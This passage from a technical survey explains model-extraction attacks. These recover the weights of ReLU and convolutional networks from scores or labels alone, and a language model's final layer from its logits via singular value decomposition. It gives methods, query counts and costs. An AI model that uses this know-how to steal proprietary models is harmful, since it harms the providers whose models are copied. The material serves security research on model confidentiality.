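In that paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers already had the signature of every neuron and recovered only the signs, although the abstract presents the experiment as a demonstration of a method for extracting all of a network's parameters. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) pointed out this discrepancy in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*. They combined the signature recovery of 2020 with the neuron wiggle in a single program and measured the whole attack.

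The wiggle made sign recovery fast. For a layer of 30 neurons, it took 6.5 seconds, whereas trying every combination of signs would have taken an estimated two months. Signature recovery, which earlier work had treated as straightforward, now took up nearly all of the running time, and it stopped working in deeper layers. Foerster and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The second layer took about eight minutes. In the fourth, the program had recovered only six neurons after 36 hours, and in the eighth it had recovered none.

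Carlini and colleagues had trained their deeper test networks on random numbers, which also turned out to make the networks easier to attack. Recovering the signatures in a second layer of 64 neurons took 135 seconds on average for a network trained on random data, but 496 and 4,650 seconds for two MNIST networks of the same size that differed only in the random seed used in training. Networks trained on real images have more neurons that seldom switch on, so their critical points are harder to find.

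Foerster and colleagues also found that voting over more than about 15 critical points did not raise confidence in a neuron's sign, and for some neurons confidence stayed low. These neurons have weights similar to those of other neurons in the layer, so any wiggle that changes one neuron's value also changes the others'. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 128 neurons, a single wrong sign in the second layer cut the copy's accuracy, measured against the original, to 95%, and five cut it to between 55% and 68%. Even one wrong sign made signature recovery fail in the next layer.

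They used this failure to test the doubtful signs. The attacker starts recovering the next layer with every combination of those signs in parallel and drops each run that produces errors. No layer they examined had more than ten doubtful neurons, so there were at most 1,024 runs, but the amount of computation is exponential again if the number of doubtful neurons grows with the size of the network.

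In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) explained why signature recovery broke down in deeper layers. One cause is a shortage of independent equations. If only four first-layer neurons are active at some input, small changes to that input can change the values in later layers in at most four independent directions. If six second-layer neurons are active, the attacker must then find six unknown weights for each third-layer neuron from only four independent equations. Many sets of weights satisfy those equations, and the original method returned one of them as if it were the answer. Liu and colleagues added independent equations until the answer was correct.

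The other cause is that critical points from later layers sometimes give matching signatures, contrary to what earlier researchers had assumed, and the attack mistakes them for neurons of the current layer. Liu and colleagues developed filters to remove them. They also combined two of the sign-recovery methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues to avoid an exhaustive search over the signs of doubtful neurons.

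This was the first complete extraction method to run in polynomial time. Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space. Earlier attacks had barely recovered three layers of similar width.

This is an advance in depth, but the networks were very narrow. The CIFAR-10 network had about 25,000 parameters, 98% of them in the first layer. The copy was also much less exact than the 2020 copies of shallower networks, which had tiny error bounds that held for every input. The 1.2-million-parameter network from 2023 has layers 32 times as wide, and neither Foerster and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a complete extraction of it.

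### Other activations and unknown architectures

All of these attacks assume fully connected layers, plain ReLU and an architecture that the attacker knows. Researchers relaxed each assumption in 2025 and 2026.

PReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative sums by a learned slope, usually between 0 and 1, instead of replacing them with zero. The kink is still there, so the attacker can recover signatures as before. But the neuron no longer blocks negative sums, which makes the two sides of the boundary harder to tell apart. With a slope of 0.25, a small change in the sum reaches the next layer at full size on one side and at a quarter of its size on the other. Chen and colleagues recovered the sign and the slope together by comparing the network's linear functions on either side of a boundary. Their attack also worked when the service returned only the probabilities of the few most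 likely classes. It does not work on networks whose layers widen sharply, and they found that the 2020 method has the same limit.

Letting negative signals through may even help an attacker. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, in which the slope for negative sums is fixed in advance. On their largest synthetic architecture, they recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. A likely reason is that inactive ReLU neurons block signals between the layers on either side. The advantage did not hold for every architecture and layer, and the experiments used the target's gradients, hidden activations and true weights, which a real attacker would not have.

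A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across its input, usually an image. It is equivalent to a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on convolutional networks unchanged. However, many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Their output bends both when a neuron switches and when a different value in a window becomes the largest.

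In 2026 Chen, Tang and others published an attack that exploits these additional kinks. At each one, two patches of the image produce the same response from the kernel, which gives the attacker an equation for the kernel's weights. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for the whole kernel.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover networks of unknown width. They guess the number of neurons in a layer, starting from one, and use the attack's results to check the guess. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons and the attacker guesses 21. The extra neuron does not belong to the layer, so the next layer gives it no weight, and each signature recovered there ends in a zero. A guess of 23 would produce three zeros, and a guess of 20 or fewer would produce none. In the sign test, the output stays the same on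 exactly one side of the boundary if the width is correct, but changes on both sides if the guess is too small. Shen and colleagues used these checks to extract a range of deep ReLU networks end to end, including some with widening layers.

*Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same for convolutional networks. When the attacker solves for a neuron's weights, the nonzero ones form a small square over the image patch that the neuron takes as input. The square is the size of the kernel, and the smallest distance between neighbouring squares is how far the kernel moves at each step. The number of different kernels is the number of output channels.

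These clues come from measurements that the attacker needs anyway, so they take almost no extra work to get. For a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, recovering the parameters took about 1.5 million queries and 159 seconds. The measurements that revealed the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries and 17 of those seconds. Keeping the architecture secret is therefore a weak defence for small networks of these types.

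### How much precision the attacks need

Rounding makes everything above much harder, because a finite difference subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the two-input network returned its outputs as 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.002 apart near the value 2. With a step of 0.0001 along x₁, the true outputs on either side of the critical point (2, 0) are 2.0005 and 2.0001. Both round to 2, so the bend disappears. A step of 0.01 still works and gives a bend of 6.05 instead of the true 6. In a network with thousands of neurons, though, a step that large may cross the boundaries of other neurons and mix their bends together.

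Errors also grow with depth, because the attacker uses each recovered layer to calculate the inputs of the next. In the attack by Carlini and colleagues, finite differences gave the first layer's weights with an error of about 10⁻⁶. By the second layer the error was 10⁻⁴, which can be enough to prevent the attacker from recovering the third. They therefore refined each layer before moving on. They used the rough weights to predict where a neuron's critical points should be, searched briefly around each prediction for the true position, and used the corrected positions to form a new set of equations for the weights. This reduced the relative error from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

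Biswas and colleagues proved a bound on this kind of error for a related attack that uses only labels. The sine of the angle between a neuron's recovered and true weight vectors is at most 2ε/δ, where ε combines measurement errors with errors in the layers already recovered, and δ shrinks towards zero as the equations come closer to leaving the weights undetermined. Even when ε is very small, the recovered direction can therefore be badly wrong if the available inputs barely determine the neuron's weights. A 2026 paper by Xu, Zhang and Wang studies how finite precision affects these attacks.

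According to Foerster and colleagues, a correct wiggle typically changes the output by only about 10⁻⁹. A service that calculates with 64-bit numbers preserves such a change. For outputs of ordinary size, 32-bit numbers lose it because they hold only about seven significant digits, and 16-bit numbers hold even fewer. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this loss of precision as one reason the attacks do not apply to its own targets, which are larger convolutional networks with widening layers and 16-bit arithmetic.

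A provider could add rounding or noise on purpose. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that noise anywhere in the model's computation would easily break their attack, as would returning only the winning label. But others have since found attacks that need only labels.

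## Recovering networks that return only a label

With hard-label access, the API returns only the winning class, without scores. An attacker who crosses a critical point in the middle of the "cat" region sees "cat" on both sides and so cannot compare slopes. The label changes only at the decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal.

An attacker cannot recover the overall scale of the scores from labels alone, as with the simple classifiers of 2016. When each class has its own score, the attacker also cannot recover a constant added to every score.

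### Where the decision boundary bends

In any region where no neuron switches, the scores are linear functions of the input, so the decision boundary is flat. It usually bends where it enters the next region. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "dual point" for an input at such a bend, which lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's switching boundary. An attacker can use these bends to locate some of a network's critical points from labels alone.

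Take a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + 2·ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 2

The API returns "outside" if f is positive and "inside" otherwise. The decision boundary is a hexagon with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (2, −2).

The attacker starts with (0, 0), which is inside, and (3, 3), which is outside. Repeatedly halving the segment between them leads to (1, 1), on the boundary. A second search nearby finds (1.5, 0.5), and the two points determine the line containing the edge, x₁ + x₂ = 2. The attacker follows this line until it leaves the boundary. For example, (2.1, −0.1) and all its closest neighbours are labelled "outside". Another search finds the next edge, x₁ = 2. The two edges meet at (2, 0), which is a dual point, and the attacker can find the other five corners in the same way.

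| Neuron | Switches along | Dual points |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁) | x₁ = 0 | (0, 2) and (0, −1) |
| ReLU(x₂) | x₂ = 0 | (2, 0) and (−1, 0) |
| ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | x₁ + x₂ = 0 | (−2, 2) and (2, −2) |

The line through (−2, 2) and (2, −2) is x₁ + x₂ = 0, so the third neuron weights both inputs equally and has no bias. This is the neuron's signature, but its sign is still unknown.

In two dimensions every pair of corners lies on some line, so the attacker can't easily tell which corners belong to the same neuron. Adding a third input makes this possible. The decision boundary then consists of flat faces that meet along edges, and a neuron's switching boundary is a plane that contains one or more of these edges. Many planes pass through a single edge, so the attacker needs a second edge from the same neuron to determine the right one. Two unrelated edges almost never lie in a common plane, so a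 pair that does probably comes from one neuron. The same test works with thousands of inputs. For deeper layers, the attacker first uses the recovered layers to calculate where each dual point lies in the input space of the next layer.

### From exponential to polynomial time

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack on deep ReLU networks that uses only labels. It used the flat pieces between the bends rather than the bends themselves. The direction perpendicular to a piece gives, up to scale, the weights of the linear function that the network computes there, and that function depends on which neurons are active. In the hexagon, only the second neuron is active along the edge x₂ = 2, and the perpendicular direction, (0, 1), is that neuron's weight vector. In a network with n hidden neurons, n + 1 pieces with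 the right combinations of active neurons are enough to determine all the parameters.

But the attacker can't see which neurons are active, so the program tries every choice of n + 1 pieces, solves for the parameters each time, and discards the networks that don't fit the measurements. Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes about n·2^(n² + n + k) steps for k hidden layers, which is 2²³ steps for four neurons in one layer and more than 2⁴²⁰ for 20 neurons in two layers. Their test networks had at most four hidden neurons, although one had 100,489 parameters because it took 25,120 inputs. The method was also limited to two classes. Carlini and colleagues later described its number of queries as polynomial, but Chen and colleagues' own estimate of that number doubles with every added neuron.

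Carlini and colleagues replaced this guessing with dual points, which also made the attack work for any number of classes. To find a neuron's sign, the attacker starts at one of the neuron's dual points and walks along the decision boundary in both directions until it bends because a neuron in a later layer has switched. On the active side, the target neuron passes its changes on to the later layers, so their neurons tend to switch sooner. The side with the shorter walk therefore gets a vote as the active side. The attacker ignores bends from earlier layers, which are recognisable because those layers are already known. Each vote is weak evidence, so the attacker needs many of them. If 55% of the votes are correct, it takes about 1,000 to be 99% confident.

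Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. The recovered weights were usually accurate to 18 bits or more, and all 832 signs were correct. But the test relied on more than labels. The program calculated the directions of the decision boundary from the network's own parameters, and it had exact copies of all the earlier layers when it attacked each new one. The reported time excludes grouping the dual points by neuron, which would have taken weeks. The experiment shows that the individual steps work when their inputs are accurate, but a complete implementation was left to future work.

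### Neurons that stay on

The claim of polynomial time assumes that the attacker can find dual points for every neuron. The two-neuron network from the previous section shows how this can fail:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 5

Suppose the API reports only whether f is positive. The decision boundary has a single bend, at (8/3, −4/3), where the neuron with weights (2, 1) switches. The other neuron is active along the whole boundary, because the output is at least 5 wherever that neuron is inactive. Replacing its ReLU with the plain sum x₁ − x₂ + 1 would not change any label, so no number of queries can reveal where this neuron switches.

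Carlini and colleagues knew that their attack would miss neurons that stay on or stay off across its queries, but thought such neurons unlikely in normally trained networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) tested this on trained networks in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*. Some neurons stayed in the same state over many queries, and the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch grew exponentially with depth. An attacker can safely ignore neurons that are always off, but one who ignores the weights of a neuron that is always on will calculate the inputs to later layers incorrectly.

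Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that an always-active neuron is just a linear function. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes the sum 2a + 3p − 20, where a is the output of an ordinary neuron and p is the output of the always-active one. If p = u₁ + 2u₂ + 5, where u₁ and u₂ are inputs to its layer, the sum becomes

2a + 3u₁ + 6u₂ − 5.

The attacker treats a, u₁ and u₂ as the inputs of the next-layer neuron and recovers that neuron's signature, (2, 3, 6), from its dual points. This gives the always-active neuron's weights multiplied by 3, which is enough to calculate what the always-active neuron contributes. The copy matches the original while this neuron stays on, but may be wrong on the rare inputs that switch it off, so the result is slightly weaker than functional equivalence on every input.

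### Faster grouping and more reliable signs

Grouping the dual points was the slowest step in Carlini and colleagues' attack because it compared large sets of vectors for every pair of points. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, found two much faster tests. One uses only the normals, the directions perpendicular to the two faces that meet at a dual point. A neuron's weight vector always lies in the plane that its two normals span. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, their four normals therefore span at most three dimensions, while four unrelated normals usually span four. The other test calculates an approximate signature from each dual point and checks whether any two are nearly parallel. With 2,000 dual points, this took about a minute, compared with roughly 847 hours for the original method.

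Using labels, Chen and colleagues recovered the signatures of the first two hidden layers of an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, along with 26 signatures in the third. From a network with the same architecture as the 935,370-parameter classifier, they recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but they used gradients from inside the network to find the dual points.

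The same paper extends the attack to convolutional networks with max pooling. Because the kernel is the same across the image, dual points from different positions give information about the same weights. The attacker can combine these points instead of looking for two from the same neuron. The attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) describe an end-to-end attack on convolutional networks that also needs only labels.

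Walking along the decision boundary gave many wrong signs in deep networks, so two methods from 2026 instead compare the normals on either side of a dual point. The normal on the active side contains the neuron's weights as an extra term, so it tends to line up with them more closely than the other normal does. In the hexagon, the neuron ReLU(x₁) has weights (1, 0) and switches at (0, 2) and (0, −1). The squared cosine of the angle between a normal and these weights measures how closely they line up.

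| Dual point | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The right side has the higher average, and the neuron is indeed active there. The point (0, −1) alone would have given the wrong answer, so this method also needs many points.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) adds corrections for the distortion that earlier layers introduce and for neurons whose weights point in similar directions. Recovering the signs takes no further queries because the attacker has already measured the normals to recover the signatures. On an MNIST network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, the corrected method used 50 dual points per neuron and recovered 506 of 510 signs correctly, while the walking method recovered 337 from the same points. Both methods started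 with exact signatures and exact earlier layers.

*Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the normal is longer on average on the active side. On a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, Tang and colleagues found that only 52% to 57% of the walking method's votes were correct. The method got nine of the 64 signs in the seventh layer wrong, and one of these errors had the 20th-highest confidence. An attacker correcting the layer by trying out the doubtful signs would therefore have had to test 2⁴⁵ combinations. Tang and colleagues combined their own votes with a system of linear equations and recovered all 512 signs, again assuming that the attacker already knew the signatures and the earlier layers.

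### Complete attacks from labels alone

According to Ito and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues have since added a complete attack that uses only labels to their paper. The target network has 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, and it was not trained on data. Its hidden weights are orthogonal, and its biases are adjusted so that each neuron is active on about half of the inputs. Ito and colleagues point out that this makes the signs much easier to find.

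Ito and colleagues then carried out the first complete attack on trained deep networks. They attacked two MNIST and two Fashion-MNIST classifiers, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 14,000 parameters. In deeper layers, several dual points can lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary, and the attack may then mistake that piece for a neuron. This problem doesn't arise when the attacker can see scores. The attack rejects any candidate neuron that lines up with the measured normals at nearly every point. It also looks for new places where the candidate should switch and checks that the decision boundary bends there. When a neuron's signature still had gaps, the researchers searched for more informative dual points or filled the gaps by cross-layer extraction.

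The attack recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1% of random inputs. None of the four networks had a neuron that was always active, so the obstacle from the 2025 paper did not arise in its full form. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. These inputs were noise, so the figures do not directly measure agreement on pictures of digits or clothes.

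The table compares the resources used in the main experiments. In the network names, "16×4" means four layers of 16 neurons. In every experiment, the attacker knew the architecture.

| Attack | Network | Starting point | Queries | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 25120-4-1 | Labels | 107 million | Several hours on one core |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | 3072-256×3-64-10 | Exact earlier layers and internal gradients | Total not given; millions of dual points for deeper layers | 16 hours for signatures and 8.5 for signs, without grouping |
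| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | 64-64×4-10, second-layer signatures | Labels | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | Labels | 2.1 billion | 12.7 hours |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 192-64×8-10, signs only | Known signatures and earlier layers; internal normals | 2.4 billion (estimate) | 28 minutes |
| Tang and colleagues, 2026 | 64-96×3-32-10, signs only | Known signatures and earlier layers | 439 million | 39 minutes |
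| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784-16×4-10 | Labels | 5.3 billion | 2 to 4 minutes, after collecting dual points |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | 784-16×6-10 | Labels | 106 billion | 47 to 66 minutes for signatures, after collecting dual points |

Nearly all the queries in the complete attacks went into collecting dual points, at about 265,000 queries per point. At Google's minimum 2016 price, the queries would have cost about $2.7 million for a network with four hidden layers and $53 million for one with six, far more than a 14,000-parameter digit classifier is worth. On LeNet-5, the attack using only labels took about 13 times as many queries as an earlier attack that recovered the same layers from full scores with about 164 million queries.

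Extraction therefore takes many more queries when a provider returns only labels, and a limit on queries could make these particular attacks impractical. The attacks also need high-precision arithmetic and the ability to submit any real numbers as inputs, which a text-only language model does not allow. But when these conditions were met, the attacks recovered almost all the parameters of small ReLU networks from labels alone.

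## Recovering a language model's final layer from its logits

The attacks on ReLU networks start at the input and work towards the output. They cannot be used on a production language model, because its inputs are tokens and it has attention and normalisation layers, which the attacks cannot handle. The model's last step is much simpler, since it only multiplies the hidden vector by W. In 2024, two groups independently worked out how to attack this step first. Their methods need the full list of logits for each prompt, which an attacker can often rebuild from an API that returns less.

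### When only the last layer is secret

If the attacker knew the hidden vectors, finding W would be no harder than solving a logistic regression. Each logit would give a linear equation in the weights of one row of W.

In *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied text classifiers made of a public encoder, such as BERT, and one private layer. The encoder turns a text into a vector of n numbers, and the private layer turns that vector into a score, or logit, for each class. The attacker runs the encoder on some texts to get their vectors, sends the same texts to the API, and solves for the private layer. In theory n + 1 texts are enough. The attacker has to know the vectors but doesn't have to choose them, because vectors from different texts almost always give independent equations. If the API returns logprobs instead of logits,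 the differences between the logprobs still determine the layer up to the same vector added to every row.

When the task was to classify sentiment as positive or negative, the attack took 769 queries for BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 entries. The copy agreed with the original on every input tested. It also did so on MNLI, a task with three classes about how two sentences relate, after 1,536 queries. Ordinary sentences worked as queries, so a provider looking for strange inputs would probably not notice the attack.

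These targets were poor classifiers, however. The developer had frozen the encoder and trained only the last layer, and the BERT-base model was right on 43% of MNLI questions, where guessing would score 33%. Fine-tuning the encoder as well raised accuracy to 83%, but then the public encoder's vectors no longer matched those of the fine-tuned encoder. The copy's agreement with the fine-tuned model fell to 44% on MNLI and 83% on the sentiment task.

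Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid attack. They first trained a copy on the API's answers, then used the copy's encoder to estimate the hidden vectors and solved for the last layer again. With 39,270 queries, this raised agreement on MNLI from 65.4% to 69.4% for one model, DistilBERT. Most other gains were smaller. Solving equations added little without good estimates of the hidden vectors.

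### Why the logits fill only h dimensions

The 2024 attacks do not require the hidden vectors. They rely on a hidden vector having far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens.

For example, a model might have a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 2), and the attacker sees only the logits in the last three columns.

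| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The third list of logits is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. For token C, that is 2.4 + 1.6 = 4, and the same two factors work for the other tokens. Four unrelated numbers would almost never fit like this. The logits fit because the hidden vector (2, 2) is 0.8 times (1, 2) plus 0.4 times (3, 1), and multiplying by W preserves such combinations. Any pair of numbers is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so every output the model can produce is a combination of the first two outputs. All the outputs therefore lie in one plane, even though each has four entries.

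A language model's logit vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace of a space with one dimension per vocabulary token, where h is the width of the model's final hidden layer. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, h is 4,096, so once an attacker has 4,096 linearly independent outputs, every further list of 32,000 logits is a linear combination of them.

A full list of logprobs works as well as the logits, because subtracting the average from either list gives the same result. For prompt 1, the result is (−0.25, 0.75, 1.75, −2.25). Subtracting the average is linear, so the adjusted outputs still span at most h dimensions.

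### Counting the dimensions

The attacker can count the independent outputs among thousands with a standard tool called singular value decomposition, or SVD. It finds the direction in which a collection of vectors extends furthest, then the direction at right angles to it in which they extend furthest, and so on. The extent in each direction is called a singular value. For example, each point on a sheet of paper held at an angle in a room has three coordinates, but SVD would give two large singular values and a third close to zero, because the sheet has almost no thickness.

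SVD factors a matrix Q as Q = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the directions, Σ contains the singular values, and V describes how to combine the directions to get each original vector. The singular values of the toy model's three outputs are 7.91, 2.55 and 0, so the attacker can tell that h = 2.

Carlini and colleagues' attack on production language models sends more random prompts than any plausible value of h and stacks the logits in a matrix. It then computes the matrix's singular values and counts the large ones. The count can never exceed h, and it equals h if the hidden vectors extend in all h directions and no column of W is a combination of the others. Both conditions would normally hold in a trained model. Rounding errors make the remaining singular values tiny rather than exactly zero, so the attack sorts the values and looks for the place where one is many times larger than the next.

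For a version of the open model Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters and a hidden dimension h of 2,048, each extra query added another large singular value until there were about 2,048, and further queries added none. The attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than h tokens for this count, not the whole vocabulary.

### Recovering W up to an unknown matrix

The same decomposition also gives the final layer. Multiplying U by Σ, and keeping only the columns with large singular values, gives a matrix with one row per token and h columns, the same shape as W. Carlini and colleagues prove that it equals W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. For the toy model, the calculation gives this:

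| Token | True row of W | Recovered row of UΣ |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (3.63, 0.89) |
| B | (0, 1) | (2.76, −1.17) |
| C | (1, 1) | (6.40, −0.28) |
| D | (1, −1) | (0.87, 2.06) |

The numbers look nothing like W, but the relations between tokens are the same. In both columns, C's row is A's plus B's (apart from rounding) and D's is A's minus B's. The remaining factor, Vᵀ, contains each prompt's hidden vector in the same unknown coordinates, so the attacker also gets distorted versions of the hidden vectors.

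Carlini and colleagues tested both steps on six models whose weights were public. They scored the recovered matrix by finding the G that brought it closest to the true W and measuring the remaining root-mean-square error.

| Model | True h | Recovered h | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
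| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

For comparison, the error between the true weights and those of a randomly initialised model was 0.02. That is 33 to 50 times the error for the GPT-2 models and at least 250 times the error for the others.

The close fit is real, even though the best G is chosen after the fact. For LLaMA 65B, G has 67 million adjustable entries and W has 262 million, so a random matrix of the same shape, aligned in the same way, would still leave an error about 86% as large as the weights themselves. A real attacker couldn't do this alignment, because it requires the true W.

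### Why GPT-2 Small appears to have 757 dimensions

The one clear miss in the table is GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden dimension of 768. Carlini and colleagues collected the model's final hidden vectors directly for 10,000 queries and found that, at the model's default precision, they spanned only 757 dimensions. When they ran the model with 64-bit numbers, all 768 dimensions appeared, but about a dozen had singular values so much smaller than the rest that rounding errors had hidden them at the lower precision.

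So the attack correctly measured the number of dimensions the model effectively used, which can be smaller than the number its designers gave it. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, reproduced this result with a toy model by confining its hidden vectors to fewer dimensions. The attack again gave the smaller number.

### Rounding and noise

Providers often quantise a model, storing its weights with only 8 or 4 bits each to save memory. Carlini and colleagues did this to LLaMA 7B and recovered the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries as at 16 bits. The dimension stays the same because rounding the earlier layers changes the hidden vector slightly but leaves it with h entries, and a rounded W still has h columns. Only errors in the logits themselves can move an output out of the subspace.

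Khilar added such errors deliberately, using a toy model with h = 64 and logits of roughly unit size. The attack still found 64 dimensions when the noise was as large as the logits, although the 64th singular value was then only 2.56 times the 65th. The noise affected the recovered W much more. The error in W grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 at a noise level of 0.0001 to 0.036 at a level of 1. In a real model with some very weak directions, like GPT-2 Small, noise would probably hide those directions at much lower levels than in this toy model.

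### Why W itself stays hidden

More queries would not reveal G. Take the toy model again and double the first entry in every row of W:

W′ has the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (2, −1).

If the hidden vector for prompt 1 is (0.5, 2) instead of (1, 2), W′ gives the same logits as W did, 1, 2, 3 and −1. Halving the first entry of every hidden vector makes the logits from W′ match those from W on every prompt.

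This is an obstacle only if a real transformer can produce the altered hidden vectors, and Carlini and colleagues showed that it can. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, which eventually becomes the hidden vector. Ignoring normalisation for now, we can multiply every layer's output weights by any invertible matrix S, so that the running vector becomes S times what it was. We then multiply every layer's input weights by S⁻¹, so that each layer still receives the same values as before. Finally, we replace W with W·S⁻¹. The new model has a different final layer but gives the same logits as the original for every prompt, so no attacker can tell which of the two is behind the API.

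An attacker who knows something else about the weights might do better. If the provider has quantised W to 4 or 8 bits per entry, each entry can take only a limited set of values. Infinitely many matrices fit the logits, but Carlini and colleagues expect only one to have every entry in that set. Finding it is NP-hard in general, although particular cases may be easier. Providers also generally leave the final layer unquantised, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025).

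### From a sphere to an ellipsoid

Normalisation limits the choice of S. Nearly all current language models rescale the running vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, which places it on a sphere. Most then apply learned scale factors, and some add a learned bias, but the attacker can treat both as part of the final layer. Halving the first entry of (1, 2) gives (0.5, 2), which has a different length, so the rest of the model could no longer make that change undetected.

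Multiplying a sphere by a matrix stretches it into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, and the shape of this ellipsoid tells the attacker how W stretches the hidden vectors. Suppose the toy model normalises its hidden vectors to length 1 and its final layer is W′. Three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The logits u and v of tokens A and B are then (2, 0), (1.2, 0.8) and (1.6, −0.6). An ellipse centred on zero has the equation

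a·u² + b·uv + c·v² = 1.

Each output gives one linear equation in a, b and c. The solution is a = 0.25, b = 0 and c = 1, so the ellipse is twice as wide as it is tall. If the final layer were W, it would be a circle, so the attacker can tell the two matrices apart.

But the attacker still can't tell how the sphere was rotated before W stretched it, because a rotated sphere looks the same. Rotating every hidden vector and rotating W to compensate leaves all the logits unchanged. The earlier construction works for a transformer with normalisation as long as S is a rotation or reflection, since these preserve length. (With LayerNorm, S must also preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1) up to sign.) As Khilar puts it, recovery up to such a matrix is the best anyone can do from logits alone.

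For LLaMA 65B, this still reduces the unknown matrix from 67 million free parameters to about half that. The attacker also learns the length of each token's row and the angle between any two rows, which an arbitrary G would distort.

### What the ellipsoid costs

The toy ellipse had three unknowns. An ellipsoid in h dimensions has h(h + 1)/2 unknowns for its shape and another h for its centre, which a learned bias can move away from zero. For h = 4,096, finding them all takes 8,394,752 outputs, whereas the basic attack needs only a few more than 4,096. Standard methods for solving that many equations take time proportional to h⁶, so doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the time by 64.

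Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on a Pythia model with 14 million parameters and considered it too expensive for large production models. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the price of the outputs in 2025, using OpenAI's prices and assuming an API that returns a few logprobs at a time.

| Model size | Hidden dimension | Outputs needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
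| GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an estimated upper limit | 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if it cost as much as GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Computing time is the more serious problem. Researchers timed one fitting algorithm on 64 processors for ellipsoids with 8 to 256 dimensions. Extrapolating from these runs, they estimated that fitting the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn that such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide. In theory, faster matrix multiplication lowers the exponent that describes how computing time grows with dimension. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the exponent works out to about 4.7 with the best known method, but the computation is still slow in practice.

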